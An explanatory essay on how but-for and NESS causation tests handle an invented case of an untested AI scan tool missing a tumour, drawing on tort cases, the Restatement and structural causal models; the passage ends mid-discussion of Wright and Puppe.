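# Choosing what to hold fixed in but-for causation when an AI system is involved in harm

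## The but-for test and the choices it leaves open

To decide whether one person's conduct caused another person's injury, courts in the English-speaking world most often use the but-for test, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the conduct. If it would have, the conduct was not a cause. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, quotes a draft of the *Restatement*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, under which conduct is a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". Judges and jurors mostly apply this test without trouble. If a man sues a manufacturer for leaving a warning off a product, and then admits that he would not have read one, he will probably lose.

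The word "without" is hard to apply because anyone using the test must imagine a course of events that never took place (a counterfactual) and decide what it includes.

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool that reports each chest scan as clear or suspicious. One patient's scan shows a tumour that any radiologist who looked at the scan would see, but the tool reports it as clear. The developer has not tested the tool on the hospital's type of scanner. The radiologist, whose job is to check the tool's reports, signs this one off without opening the scan. Another doctor later finds the cancer, but treatment comes too late.

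The detail about the scanner is realistic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, the American medical device regulator, noted that developers can over-train an imaging model on features that are specific to particular scanners and have little to do with the patient's anatomy or illness. *Pulmonary nodules*, a 2026 review, lists performance across scanners and vendors among the major bottlenecks for AI that assesses lung nodules. Still, a gap in testing does not by itself explain a missed tumour. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that one commercial X-ray tool performed differently from centre to centre, but the study's design could not separate the many possible reasons, which included the detector, the mix of patients, portable machines and image processing.

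We can't determine whether the developer caused the harm without first deciding what replaces the missing test, which other facts stay the same, and which people may react to the change.

The first choice is what to imagine the developer doing instead. It could have tested the tool on this scanner, found the weakness and fixed it, and the tool would have flagged the tumour. It could have found the weakness and told hospitals with that scanner not to use the tool, and a radiologist would have read the scan unaided. Or it could have run a respectable test that happened to include no tumours like this one, and sold the same tool with the same blind spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the difficulty with an older example, in which someone negligently destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns without one. If we remove the act of destruction, "what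 are we to replace it with?" An intact life preserver is the obvious candidate, but heavy seas might have wrecked it instead.

The test also leaves open which surrounding facts to hold fixed. Suppose the hospital had a three-month wait for surgery at the time. If we hold that wait fixed, an earlier diagnosis might have helped the patient very little.

Deciding what to hold fixed is harder for people than for waiting lists, because people respond to changes. A radiologist who saw a flag on the screen would probably have opened the scan. But this radiologist signed off a report without looking, and one could hold that conduct fixed, so that the flag appears and nobody acts on it.

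Lawyers have no settled way of making these choices. Teng, a doctoral candidate in law at Oxford, observes that private law seems to use different counterfactuals for different claims, and calls the concept undertheorised.

### The legal terms

The patient's family would most likely sue in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. They would have to show that the developer owed reasonable care to people like the patient (duty) and fell short of that care by releasing the tool for use on this scanner without testing it there (breach). They would also have to show that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, usually by the but-for test. Proximate cause further limits liability. A defendant who did cause the harm in fact may still not be liable if the harm was too remote or unforeseeable, or if someone else's intervening act was enough to shift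 responsibility.

The breach is only part of a defendant's conduct. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in an essay also called *Causation in the Law*, points out that in many legal systems an injured road user cannot win just by showing that a motorist drove negligently and caused the injury while doing so. The negligence itself must have made the difference. So the family's complaint has to be about the missing test, not about the developer selling an AI tool at all.

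Claimants need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities (American courts call it preponderance of the evidence), which means showing that it is more likely true than not, or above 50%. That can still be hard when the claim is about events that never happened. In the life preserver example, the claimant must show that if one had been on board, someone would probably have thought to throw it, and would have thrown it in time and far enough.

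*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' view that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. An Alabama case involving older software is a near parallel. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, had several tests at a clinic. The clinic sent the measurements to a company, HeartWise, whose software classified each result as normal or abnormal according to set protocols. The ultrasound of his left ventricle came back as normal. Sampson died that October of an arrhythmia, which an autopsy traced to a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died.

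His widow sued, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2023. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, her negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because she had no evidence that the company had entered data carelessly or used inaccurate protocols, and her own cardiologist testified that a screening programme like this one could not diagnose the condition. The cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through it. The choice of replacement matters a good deal here, because a flawless run of the same programme would still not have diagnosed the condition, while a full diagnostic echocardiogram might have. Her fraud claim against the clinic failed on essentially a but-for ground, because she lacked substantial evidence that Sampson would have acted differently if he had not seen HeartWise's materials in the waiting room.

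(The case has already acquired a simpler version. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, puts the developer's escape down to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to doctors. The court gave other grounds too, and it revived the fraud claim against HeartWise.)

### The scan case as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a way of writing these choices down. It consists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, of a set of variables and a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its immediate causes. The scan case needs four variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

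- $A$: the tool flags the tumour
- $R$: the radiologist detects it
- $T$: the patient gets timely treatment
- $H$: the patient suffers the harm

There is one equation for each effect:

$$R = A, \qquad T = R, \qquad H = 1 - T$$

In this version, the radiologist detects the tumour if and only if the tool flags it, treatment is timely if the radiologist detects the tumour, and timely treatment prevents the harm. $A$ has no equation because its value comes from outside the model. On the day, $A$ was 0, so $R$ and $T$ were 0 and $H$ was 1.

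*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. The model also leaves out many conditions, such as the scanner having power and the patient keeping the appointment. These conditions stay at values that make the equations appropriate, as the presence of oxygen does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's model of a gas grill.

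Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, overriding its usual equation if it has one and leaving every other equation alone. This can change the variable's effects but not its causes. If someone sets $R$ to 1, the patient gets treatment, but the tool has still reported the scan as clear. Holding a variable fixed means intervening to set it to the value it actually had.

| What the modeller sets | $A$ | $R$ | $T$ | $H$ |
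|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (events as they happened) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ to 1, with $R$ free to respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ to 1, with $R$ held fixed at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $R$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle rows use the same equations and the same correction to the tool's output, but they give opposite answers about the harm because only one allows the radiologist to react.

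The equation $R = A$ assumes that the radiologist opens the scans the tool flags and signs off the rest unread. If the radiologist signs off every scan unread, the right equation is $R = 0$, and no flag could help, whether or not we hold people fixed. Which equation is right is a question of fact, and evidence about how the radiologist handled other flagged scans would bear on it.

Notice too that the developer's testing is not among the variables. Setting $A$ to 1 takes it for granted that a proper test would have ended with a tool that flagged this tumour. One could add a variable for the test, and the developer's lawyers might well insist on it. Halpern and Hitchcock draw the line like this: once the modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but the picking is partly subjective. Their example is a car crash that a traffic engineer puts down to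 the design of the road, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. All of these are reasonable answers, and each goes with a different choice of variables. A lawyer therefore has to be able to defend the model as well as the facts that go into it. (Halpern and Hitchcock go on to define "actual cause" formally within such models, which takes more machinery than the but-for test.)

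In real cases, each link also has a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that proper testing would have led to a flag, an 80% chance that the radiologist would then have detected the tumour, and a 70% chance that treatment at that point would have worked. Each step is more likely than not. But if the flag was the only route to an earlier diagnosis, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%, so the claim would not meet the more-likely-than-not standard.

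### Two fires

The but-for test has a well-known failure that no choice of replacement can fix. Two people separately start fires, which merge and burn down a house. Each fire was big enough to do this alone. Without the first fire, the second would still have burned the house down, and vice versa, so neither fire passes the test. This is called overdetermination, which means that two or more factors were each enough to cause the harm.

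In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, lightning ($L$) strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match ($M$). If either is enough to start the fire, the equation for the fire is $F = \max(L, M)$, and neither is a but-for cause when both occur. If the forest burns only when both occur, the equation is $F = \min(L, M)$, and both are but-for causes. Gardner rejects the first result because it leaves a "causal vacuum" in which a house has burned down but nobody and nothing caused it.

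If one fire instead destroys the house before the other reaches it, the case is one of pre-emption. Most people would say that the first fire caused the loss and the second did not, but under the but-for test neither fire counts as a cause.

Courts do hold both fire-starters liable, but they are much less willing to impose liability when both wrongs are failures to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two people each fail to do something they had a duty to do, and either failure was enough for the harm, courts usually, though not always, hold neither liable. Robertson describes a 1928 example, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*. A company leased out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit the plaintiff without ever pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have made a difference without the other. The company escaped liability,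 on reasoning that would also have cleared the driver.

The scan case can look like this one, with an untested tool in place of the missing brakes and an unopened scan in place of the untouched pedal, but it differs in two ways. A brake pedal is useless without brakes, whereas a radiologist who opened the scan could have seen the tumour whatever the tool had reported. The court also knew that the driver never braked, while nobody has yet established what this radiologist would have done if the tool had flagged the scan.

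### Why AI makes the choices harder

All these problems arise in cases without AI, such as those about brakes and life preservers, but an AI system's output usually has to pass through people before it hurts anyone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes the typical bad outcome as a combination of human tendencies, system failure, and inaction or poor oversight by others. Anyone applying the but-for test must decide whether to hold each person's conduct fixed or let it change. Some of those people may have had no sign of a problem to react to. Experts cited in Bettelheim's article on liability shields worry about triage software that misjudges how serious a case is without the attending doctor knowing, and the American Medical Association adds that a doctor may be unable to verify the inputs behind a plausible recommendation.

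Generative systems also commonly pick their output partly by chance, so the same scan could produce a warning on one run and none on the next. (FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess medical devices that use such systems before sale and monitor them afterwards.) When the output is random, $A$ has no single value in the counterfactual. If a properly tested version would have flagged this tumour in seven runs out of ten, someone has to decide whether that counts as flagging it.

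There is also often no agreed version of the same task without the AI system. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, jurors can imagine the same driver on the same road at a safe speed. For the scan, "without the AI" might mean a radiologist reading alone, two radiologists reading independently, a competitor's tool, or last year's version of this one. These alternatives would not all have caught the same tumours. A hospital that has cut its reading staff since buying the tool may also be unable to return to its old way of working. In that case, the patient would not otherwise have had a rested radiologist with ten minutes for each scan.

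## Tort law's rule: correct the breach and leave the rest as it was

The orthodox legal answer to these questions is short. The *Restatement* puts the but-for test in its section 26, and the final text, which Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces, keeps the draft wording. That wording leaves open what to put in the conduct's place. Robertson, a torts professor at the University of Texas, filled the gap for negligence cases in a 1997 article, *The Common Sense of Cause in Fact*, with a procedure that has four steps:

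1. Identify the injury the claimant is suing over.
2. Identify the conduct that the claimant says was negligent.
3. Imagine the defendant correcting that conduct just far enough to make it non-negligent, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the claimant would then probably have escaped the injury.

Take a driver who hits a pedestrian at 40 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit. Suppose the car needs 36 metres to stop from 40 mph and 23 metres from 30 mph. If the pedestrian stepped out 30 metres ahead, a driver at the limit would have stopped in time, so the speeding caused the injury. If the pedestrian stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car would have hit them at either speed. Even then the driver may not be in the clear, because a slower car might have broken a leg where the faster one killed. That's why the procedure begins with the injury. (When a speeding driver argues that nobody could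 have stopped in time, Robertson expects the judge to leave the point to the jury.)

A litigant can also create difficulty at the second step. Sharon Cannon, who was drunk, drove through a stop sign and hit a car in which Julie Holmgren was a passenger. Holmgren's lawyers asked Cannon's insurer, State Farm, to admit that driving through the stop sign had caused the collision. State Farm refused, and later explained that the cause might have been drinking, inattention or speed. According to Open Casebook, the trial judge penalised State Farm, and the appeal court remarked that the company's doubts did more credit to its philosophy than to its regard for court procedure. Under Robertson's steps, State Farm's list of candidates is no reason for doubt, because each candidate is corrected separately and more than one can be a cause. If a sober Cannon would have stopped at the sign, the drinking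 and the failure to stop were both causes.

### Why the driver isn't imagined at home

If we imagined the speeding driver staying at home, every collision on the journey would pass the test whether or not the speeding contributed to it, including one that no driver could have avoided. In *If*, an article on counterfactuals in law, Strassfeld (1992) follows the legal scholar Richard Wright in requiring, as Gardner does, that the wrongful aspect of the conduct itself be a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, courts only "occasionally and inconsistently" let a defendant off because the harm depended on the act but not on what was culpable about it.

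The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1961 for subtracting the wrong and putting nothing in its place, however likely a replacement might be. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, replies that this is impossible. Someone who doesn't take the train to London must do something else with the time. People who say they are only subtracting the speeding will, if asked, describe the same car going more slowly, which is still a replacement, though a conservative one.

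Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested changing the defendant's conduct only as much as is needed to make it lawful, so that a driver who did 40 in a 30 zone does 30 in the counterfactual, not 29. He made the suggestion in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), which concerned profits that people in positions of trust, such as company directors, make out of those positions, rather than negligence. He was in the minority on the point, and it wasn't needed for the decision.

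Teng would demote the minimum change to a presumption, which either side could displace with evidence of what would really have happened. The example is *Robbins v Bexley*, where a council negligently failed to prune its poplar trees. In earlier years, when the council did prune them, it had cut the crowns back harder than the law required. A court could therefore find that it would have done so again. Under a strict minimum-change rule, that history would be irrelevant. (Sandy Steel, an Oxford legal scholar, wrote a note on the case in 2014 under the title *Defining Causal Counterfactuals in Negligence*.)

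In the scan case, the two approaches could give different results. The minimum testing the law required might have missed tumours like this one. If the developer usually tested its other scanners far more thoroughly, the family would want the court to assume the usual testing, and the developer would want it to assume the minimum.

The correction also needs a starting time, which Robertson's steps don't supply. Suppose the driver had been speeding since leaving home. At a lawful speed all the way, the car would have reached the crossing a minute later, after the pedestrian had gone. If the correction starts when the driver left home, the earlier speeding was a but-for cause of the collision, even if the driver had slowed to 25 mph by the time of the impact. Courts deal with such cases under proximate cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule that a defendant is not liable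 for harm that comes about through a freakish coincidence, even if the harm would not have happened but for the wrong.

### What "change nothing else" can mean

Nobody can follow Robertson's third step literally, because changing one fact forces changes in others. If every other fact stayed the same, the pedestrian would still be lying in the road. Strassfeld quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the counterfactual "if kangaroos had no tails they would topple over". Lewis wrote that we might try to imagine kangaroos without tails and everything else as it is, but we would then have to explain what made the tracks in the sand.

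A workable version of the rule is to correct the breach, let the consequences follow, and leave everything the breach did not influence as it was. Teng describes the ordinary legal method in roughly these terms. In a structural causal model, it is an intervention on the breach alone. It therefore matches the row of the scan table in which the tool flags the tumour and the radiologist is free to respond. Using the row in which the missed diagnosis is held fixed needs further argument.

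The claimant's state of health before the wrong therefore stays as it was. A driver who injures someone with an abnormally thin skull can't ask the court to imagine an ordinary one. The same rule can also work against claimants. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, as Teng recounts, a man whose employer had negligently injured him later developed myelopathy, a disease of the spinal cord, from natural causes. The disease would have stopped him working even without the injury, so the employer did not have to pay for the earnings he lost after the disease began.

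Courts also hold the setting fixed, such as a wet road or a three-month wait for surgery, unless the breach helped to bring it about. They hold the law fixed as well. In *Hemmati* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the government, which had detained people unlawfully, could not defeat their claims for damages by arguing that it would have changed the law to make the detention lawful had it known of the problem.

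Courts normally hold other people's independent conduct fixed as well, even if it was wrongful. If two careless drivers collide and injure a passenger, and the crash would not have happened had either been careful, a court testing the first driver's carelessness imagines that driver being careful and the other still careless. There would then have been no crash, so the first driver's carelessness counts as a cause. By the same test, so does the second driver's.

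In some cases, judges don't leave everything else as it was if another person's wrong would then free the defendant from liability. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a negligent driver injured a man's leg. An armed robber later shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. If the shooting stays in the counterfactual, the man would have lost the leg even without the driver's negligence, so the driver owes nothing for the period after the shooting. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, left the shooting out. Teng defends the result because the robber could argue that he was liable only for the further harm to an already damaged leg. Each wrongdoer could then use the other's wrong to reduce what he owed, and the man would not be fully compensated. Even so, the result differs strikingly from *Jobling*, where a disease counted in the defendant's favour.

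The law is unsettled on how far courts should leave out other wrongs. Teng states the exception broadly, saying that a defendant cannot rely on another wrong, whether its own or a third party's, that would have done the same damage. Steel and Williams (2025) are more guarded in *Constructing the No Breach Counterfactual*. They consider it clearly established that defendants cannot argue that they would otherwise have committed some other breach of the same duty. They also say that a ban on all hypothetical wrongdoing is "clearly not the law", and that the boundaries between the narrower rule and such a ban are unclear.

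Suppose the developer in the scan case argues that this radiologist would have ignored a flag. Ignoring it would very likely have been negligent. On Teng's broad statement, the developer can't use a third party's hypothetical negligence as an excuse. The narrow rule that Steel and Williams treat as settled doesn't rule out the argument, because it covers only the developer's own breaches.

### Predicting what people would have done

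If the defendant had not committed the breach, anyone who noticed the difference might have acted differently, and the court has to predict how. Strassfeld observes that courts are more comfortable with counterfactuals about physics than about human behaviour. They will accept an engineer's evidence that a different car frame would have stopped a pole from penetrating more than 9.9 inches. To predict what a person would have done, they often rely on habit.

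In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co.* (1962), the House of Lords considered the case of a steel erector who fell to his death in a Glasgow shipyard on a day when his employer had supplied no safety belts. His widow argued that nobody could prove what he would have done with one. She lost because the judges found enough evidence to conclude that he very probably would not have worn it. He had not worn belts for this sort of work before, and most steel erectors kept them for more dangerous jobs.

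A foundry worker in a 1974 English case did better, although he too had gone without protection. His employer had provided goggles, but the workers rejected them because they fogged up, and molten metal partly blinded him. The court held that the employer should have insisted that he wear them. The trial judge had found that this man would have obeyed a firm instruction given to him personally and backed by supervision. The two cases differ partly in what the employer had to do. A worker who would ignore a belt on a hook might still put it on if a foreman told him to, so the court has to decide what the duty required before it can predict how the worker would have responded.

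Warning signs raise the same problem. Strassfeld describes *Thomas v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, where a train killed a driver at a crossing that lacked the required warning sign. The driver had used the crossing several times, including once ten to fifteen minutes before the accident. The claim failed because he already knew about the crossing.

Sometimes the court has to predict the defendant's own behaviour. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who later had a cardiac arrest and suffered brain damage. A tube in his airway would have prevented both. The doctor said that she would not have inserted one even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. The House of Lords then asked whether leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent. If so, the family would have won,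 because the doctor could not have escaped liability for one breach by pleading another. The judges accepted expert evidence that a competent doctor might reasonably have decided against inserting the tube, and the family lost.

In *Bolitho*, the court predicts what the doctor would have done, but does not let her benefit from that prediction if the conduct would have fallen below the legal standard. The judges in *McWilliams* applied no such standard when they predicted what the victim would have done.

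Where there is no evidence of habit, many American courts presume that a consumer would have read and heeded an adequate warning, and leave the manufacturer to prove otherwise. Some allow the jury to infer this without requiring it. Strassfeld links the presumption to a comment in the 1965 *Restatement* that protected sellers by allowing those who gave a warning to assume that buyers would read and follow it. Courts then used the same assumption to help injured buyers, which the tort scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski criticised as seriously flawed logic.

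Strassfeld thinks the logic is sound, because if most people heed warnings, that is just as true when a claimant relies on it. But the drafters gave no evidence that most people do. The wording first appeared in a draft that covered only food, and the drafters barely changed it when they extended the rule to other products, though people may well treat the label on a tin differently from the label on a ladder.

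The presumption helps with proof but doesn't change what the claimant has to prove. A comment on section 28 of the current *Restatement*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, acknowledges that it can be difficult to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm, but still requires factual causation. If a court treated the tool's flag like a warning label, the patient's family could start from the assumption that the radiologist would have opened the scan. The developer could respond with records of other flagged scans that this radiologist had signed off without opening. Whether a presumption about shoppers should apply to a professional who sees hundreds of flags a week is a separate question.

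### Brakes that nobody used

*Saunders System v. Adams*, the case of the leased car with no brakes and the driver who never pressed the pedal, shows where the rule fails. Let $B$ be 1 if the brakes work, $P$ be 1 if the driver presses the pedal, and $C$ be 1 if the car hits the plaintiff. The car stops only if both $B$ and $P$ are 1:

$$C = 1 - \min(B, P)$$

In fact, $B$ and $P$ were both 0. If we correct only the company's breach, $B$ is 1, $P$ is still 0 and the car still hits the plaintiff. If we correct only the driver's breach, the driver presses the pedal, but the brake doesn't work and the car still hits the plaintiff. Each party can therefore argue that the other's breach would have caused the collision anyway. The equation can also be written as $C = \max(1 - B, 1 - P)$, which has the same form as the equation for the two fires, with a missing brake and an unpressed pedal in place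 of the lightning and the match.

The Alabama court left the driver's wrong in place and let the company benefit from it, which Teng's broad exception would forbid. William Prosser, the author of a leading American treatise on torts, thought the result badly wrong. As Robertson explains it, Prosser's solution was to treat the loss of a lawsuit as the injury. With working brakes, the driver's failure to press the pedal would have been a but-for cause, and the plaintiff could have sued the driver successfully. The company's breach had therefore deprived the plaintiff of a good lawsuit, and the company should pay for that loss. The same argument would have made the driver liable for destroying the claim against the company. The argument is ingenious, but few scholars and even fewer courts have adopted it, and a later edition of Prosser's treatise dropped it.

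The *Restatement* has a more direct exception in section 27, for multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at that time had the others been absent, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". To test the first fire, we remove the second and find that the house would have survived without the first. We then test the second fire the same way. This departs from the rule of leaving the rest as it was, because we remove the rival cause from the background before correcting the breach.

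The section's wording seems to cover the brakes case too, if a failure to act counts as an act. If the driver had braked, the missing brakes would have made the difference, and if the brakes had been fitted, the failure to use them would have. Yet courts mostly refuse liability when two omissions overdetermine a harm. A remark by the torts scholar Wex Malone, quoted by Robertson, may help explain why. Malone wrote that when a railway's fire merged with another fire, we could perceive that the railway's fire took part in the destruction. In his words, "Drama has triumphed over the syllogism." A jury can picture a fire reaching a house more easily than it can picture the role of a brake that was never fitted and never used.

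Acts and omissions are hard to tell apart in product cases. In *Sanders v. American Body Armor*, two bullets hit a policeman a split second apart. One struck his abdomen, below his bulletproof vest, and the other went through the vest into his chest. An expert said that each wound was fatal. The trial judge ruled for the manufacturer because the policeman would have died from the abdominal wound anyway. The appeal court rejected that reasoning but still found for the manufacturer on proximate cause, which Robertson calls quite implausible. One could describe the vest as part of a fatal shooting or as something that failed to prevent one, and the same ambiguity arises when an AI tool misses a tumour.

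Robertson objects that section 27 treats too many people as causes. In his example, eight people, acting independently, carelessly lean on a car at a mountain overlook, and it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to move it, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Together they supply 232%, so the car would have moved without any one of them, and nobody is a but-for cause. But three of the others would supply only 99% by themselves, and Harriet would bring that to exactly 100%. Under a comment on the section, which uses reasoning close to that of the NESS test, being necessary to one such hypothetical group is enough to make her a cause. The drafters would excuse her at a later step because her contribution was trivial, but Robertson thinks she should not count as a cause at all.

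An older test would have spared her. Garmisa (2021) recounts that the 1939 and 1965 versions of the *Restatement* let courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial" factor in the harm, and that the third version dropped this. As Robertson reads the second version, the conduct had to be enough to cause the harm by itself and roughly as large as the rival cause, and Harriet's push was neither. Courts often applied the test much more loosely than that, though, as a vague substitute for the but-for test. The reasons for dropping it persuaded the highest court of Massachusetts to use the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. (English courts have made a different exception, in *Fairchild*, for workers who can't prove which employer's asbestos made them ill.)

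### Is "the rest" a neutral background?

The best defence of the orthodox rule is that it isolates the difference the wrong made. Teng compares it to an experiment in which a scientist tests one variable by changing it and leaving the others alone. If a court corrected the driver's speed and also imagined a wider road, it would measure the combined effect of the two changes and hold the driver liable for both. Teng's own example is a gambler who would have lost his money whether or not the defendant had wronged him. If the court imagines that the man doesn't gamble, it will find a loss that the defendant did not in fact cause.

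But an experimenter decides in advance what the variable is, whereas the parties to a lawsuit may agree that the defendant broke the law and still disagree about which facts belong to the breach and which to the background. Strassfeld's best example comes from American labour law. Tiidee Products refused to bargain with its workers' union, on grounds that a court called patently frivolous. The union wanted the company to pay the workers what they would have gained from honest bargaining. Judge MacKinnon, dissenting in the federal appeal court, said the most realistic prediction was that the workers would have gained nothing. The law required the company to bargain in good faith but not to agree to anything, and a company this hostile to unions would have bargained lawfully without making concessions.

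MacKinnon corrected the breach but left the hostility in place. The supporters of compensation assumed that a company bargaining in good faith would have made some concessions, which is hard to imagine without also removing some of the hostility. The instruction to leave the rest as it was doesn't settle this, because both sides could claim to be following it. Strassfeld calls this difficulty the problem of relevant conditions, a phrase from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He adds that a more generous prediction in this case would really have been a judgment about what the company should have agreed to.

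The same problem could arise with the developer in the scan case. Suppose it skipped the scanner test because it was running out of money. If we hold the shortage fixed, we should probably imagine that the developer ran a cheap test that just met the legal standard, then warned hospitals instead of making an expensive repair. Otherwise, we can imagine that it repaired the tool. The developer will say that its finances are part of the background, and the family will say that a company that couldn't afford to test a medical tool properly should not have been selling one.

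Judges rarely discuss the choice in these terms. Strassfeld found their treatment of counterfactuals "ad hoc, localized, and inconsistent". In a suit against an airline over a young woman's death, one court found that she would have become a legislative analyst rather than gone to law school, and worked out when she would have had children and gone part-time. The National Labor Relations Board refused to guess what a single employer and union would have agreed to. In cases about falls on dark or dangerous stairs, some courts dismissed the defendant's doubts about causation as fanciful, while others dismissed the claimant's case as guesswork.

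The rule is still useful. When the breach is driving too fast and physics determines what follows, there is little room to argue about what to hold fixed, and most road accidents are probably like that. The criticism that the rule rests on an unstated choice is much stronger when the breach is hard to separate from the defendant's habits or finances, or when the harm depended on someone else's decision. Both conditions hold when a radiologist uses an untested medical tool.

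## The sufficiency view: causation is a fact and needs no chosen comparison

Richard Wright, an American torts scholar, and Ingeborg Puppe, a German law professor, think courts get into these difficulties by asking what would have happened otherwise, when they should ask how the harm actually came about. In *Causation* (2016), they endorse an old complaint by the legal scholar Leon Green that the hypothetical question takes the "eye off the ball". On their view, a court can decide whether a fire burned down a house by looking at what the fire did, without imagining what would have happened had there been no fire.

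In Wright and Puppe's example, a driver who had not been speeding might have kept to the limit, gone more slowly or played golf instead. The philosopher David Lewis tried to settle which alternative to imagine by choosing the world most like ours, and allowed a small "miracle" at the point of change so that earlier history could stay as it was. Wright and Puppe call this arbitrary. They also argue that we need causal laws to work out what would have happened. We believe a house would have survived without the fire because we know what fires do. Since we need the laws anyway, they say, we may as well apply them to what actually happened.

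### Finding a sufficient set

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed a test that does this. He called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, and the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré used a version of it in 1959. Puppe arrived at much the same test in 1980, and for years neither she nor Wright knew of the other's work. It has three steps:

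1. List the conditions that actually held, including relevant absences.
2. Find a set of them that was sufficient for the harm under causal laws.
3. Ask whether the set would still be sufficient without the defendant's conduct. If not, the conduct was a cause.

In the case of the two fires that merge, one sufficient set contains the first fire, a house, oxygen, dry fuel along the way, the right wind, and no rain or fire brigade able to stop the blaze. Without the first fire, the rest of the set is not enough to burn the house, so that fire is a cause. A matching set with the second fire in it makes that fire a cause too. The but-for test counts neither fire as a cause because it removes one while leaving the other in place, whereas a NESS set can leave out things that were present, including the other fire. When only one sufficient set exists, every member of it is also a but-for cause, so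 the two tests agree.

Wright and Puppe deny that leaving the second fire out of the set means imagining that it never burned. One still has to check that it did nothing to stop the first fire, as a firebreak burned by firefighters might have done.

Pre-emption is harder for the sufficiency view. Suppose a man drinks tea containing a poison that has no antidote, and someone shoots him dead before it takes effect. The shot is clearly a cause, because it belongs to a set of conditions, including a living victim, a bullet through a vital organ and no surgeon in time, that would not be sufficient for his death without it. But the poison, the dose and the lack of an antidote also guaranteed that the man would soon be dead, so it isn't obvious why the poisoning shouldn't count as a cause too.

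Wright and Puppe answer that guaranteeing a death is different from causing one. For poison to kill, it has to work its way through a living body, and the shot interrupted that process. Some of the conditions for death by poisoning therefore never held. In the same way, a fire that arrives after a house has burned down lacks a house to burn. (If the poison and the bullet take effect at the same moment, both sets are complete and both are causes.)

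### Repairs to the but-for test

Defenders of the but-for test have tried to get the same results by describing the injury more precisely. The man would not have died *of a gunshot wound* without the shot, so the shot becomes a but-for cause. Wright and Puppe object that one must already know the shot killed him to include the wound in the description. The same method would make his hat a cause of his death if we described the event as the death of a man in a hat.

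Adding only the time of death seems more modest, and it works when the shot kills sooner than the poison would have. It fails in a well-known puzzle where one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him. Emptying the canteen caused his death without making it happen sooner.

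Another repair, a formula used in German law, treats the rival conditions as a group. It counts each as a cause if removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm but removing all of them would have. This gives the right result for the merged fires, but it wrongly counts the poisoning as a cause of death, since the man would have lived if nobody had poisoned or shot him. Wright and Puppe make a similar criticism of section 27 of the *Restatement*, which its drafters meant to express the NESS test. The official comments use NESS reasoning, but the section itself requires the court to disregard the rival act, so it could count a pre-empted act as a cause. Some judges have accepted the NESS test itself. In *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), a federal appeal court did so but found that the claimants had not satisfied it.

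Wright argues more broadly that causation is a question of fact, which courts should keep separate from policy. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) distinguishes natural causation from legal responsibility, and both from the final allocation of liability. A court would first determine what happened and only then consider whether it is fair to make the defendant pay.

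Courts still ask a counterfactual question at that later stage. Wright and Puppe recognise a "no worse off" limit, under which someone who caused an injury may escape liability if it would almost certainly have happened anyway through a condition for which nobody was responsible. This limit fits the puzzling pair of cases about the shot leg and the spinal disease fairly well. The driver in *Baker* could not rely on the shooting because the robber was responsible for it, whereas nobody was responsible for the disease in *Jobling*. To apply the limit, a court must decide what would have happened otherwise, so it faces the same choices about what to hold fixed, but Wright's scheme makes it harder to present those choices as findings about causation.

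### Choices inside the NESS test

The causal stage also involves choices, as a disagreement between Wright and Puppe shows. Suppose 200 litres of a chemical will kill the fish in a river, and one factory spills 200 litres while another spills 100. Although the larger spill was enough alone, Wright would count the second factory as a cause. He would describe the larger spill as "at least 100 litres", which is true, and a set containing that description needs the smaller spill to reach 200. Puppe rejects this and requires the set to describe the larger spill as 200 litres.

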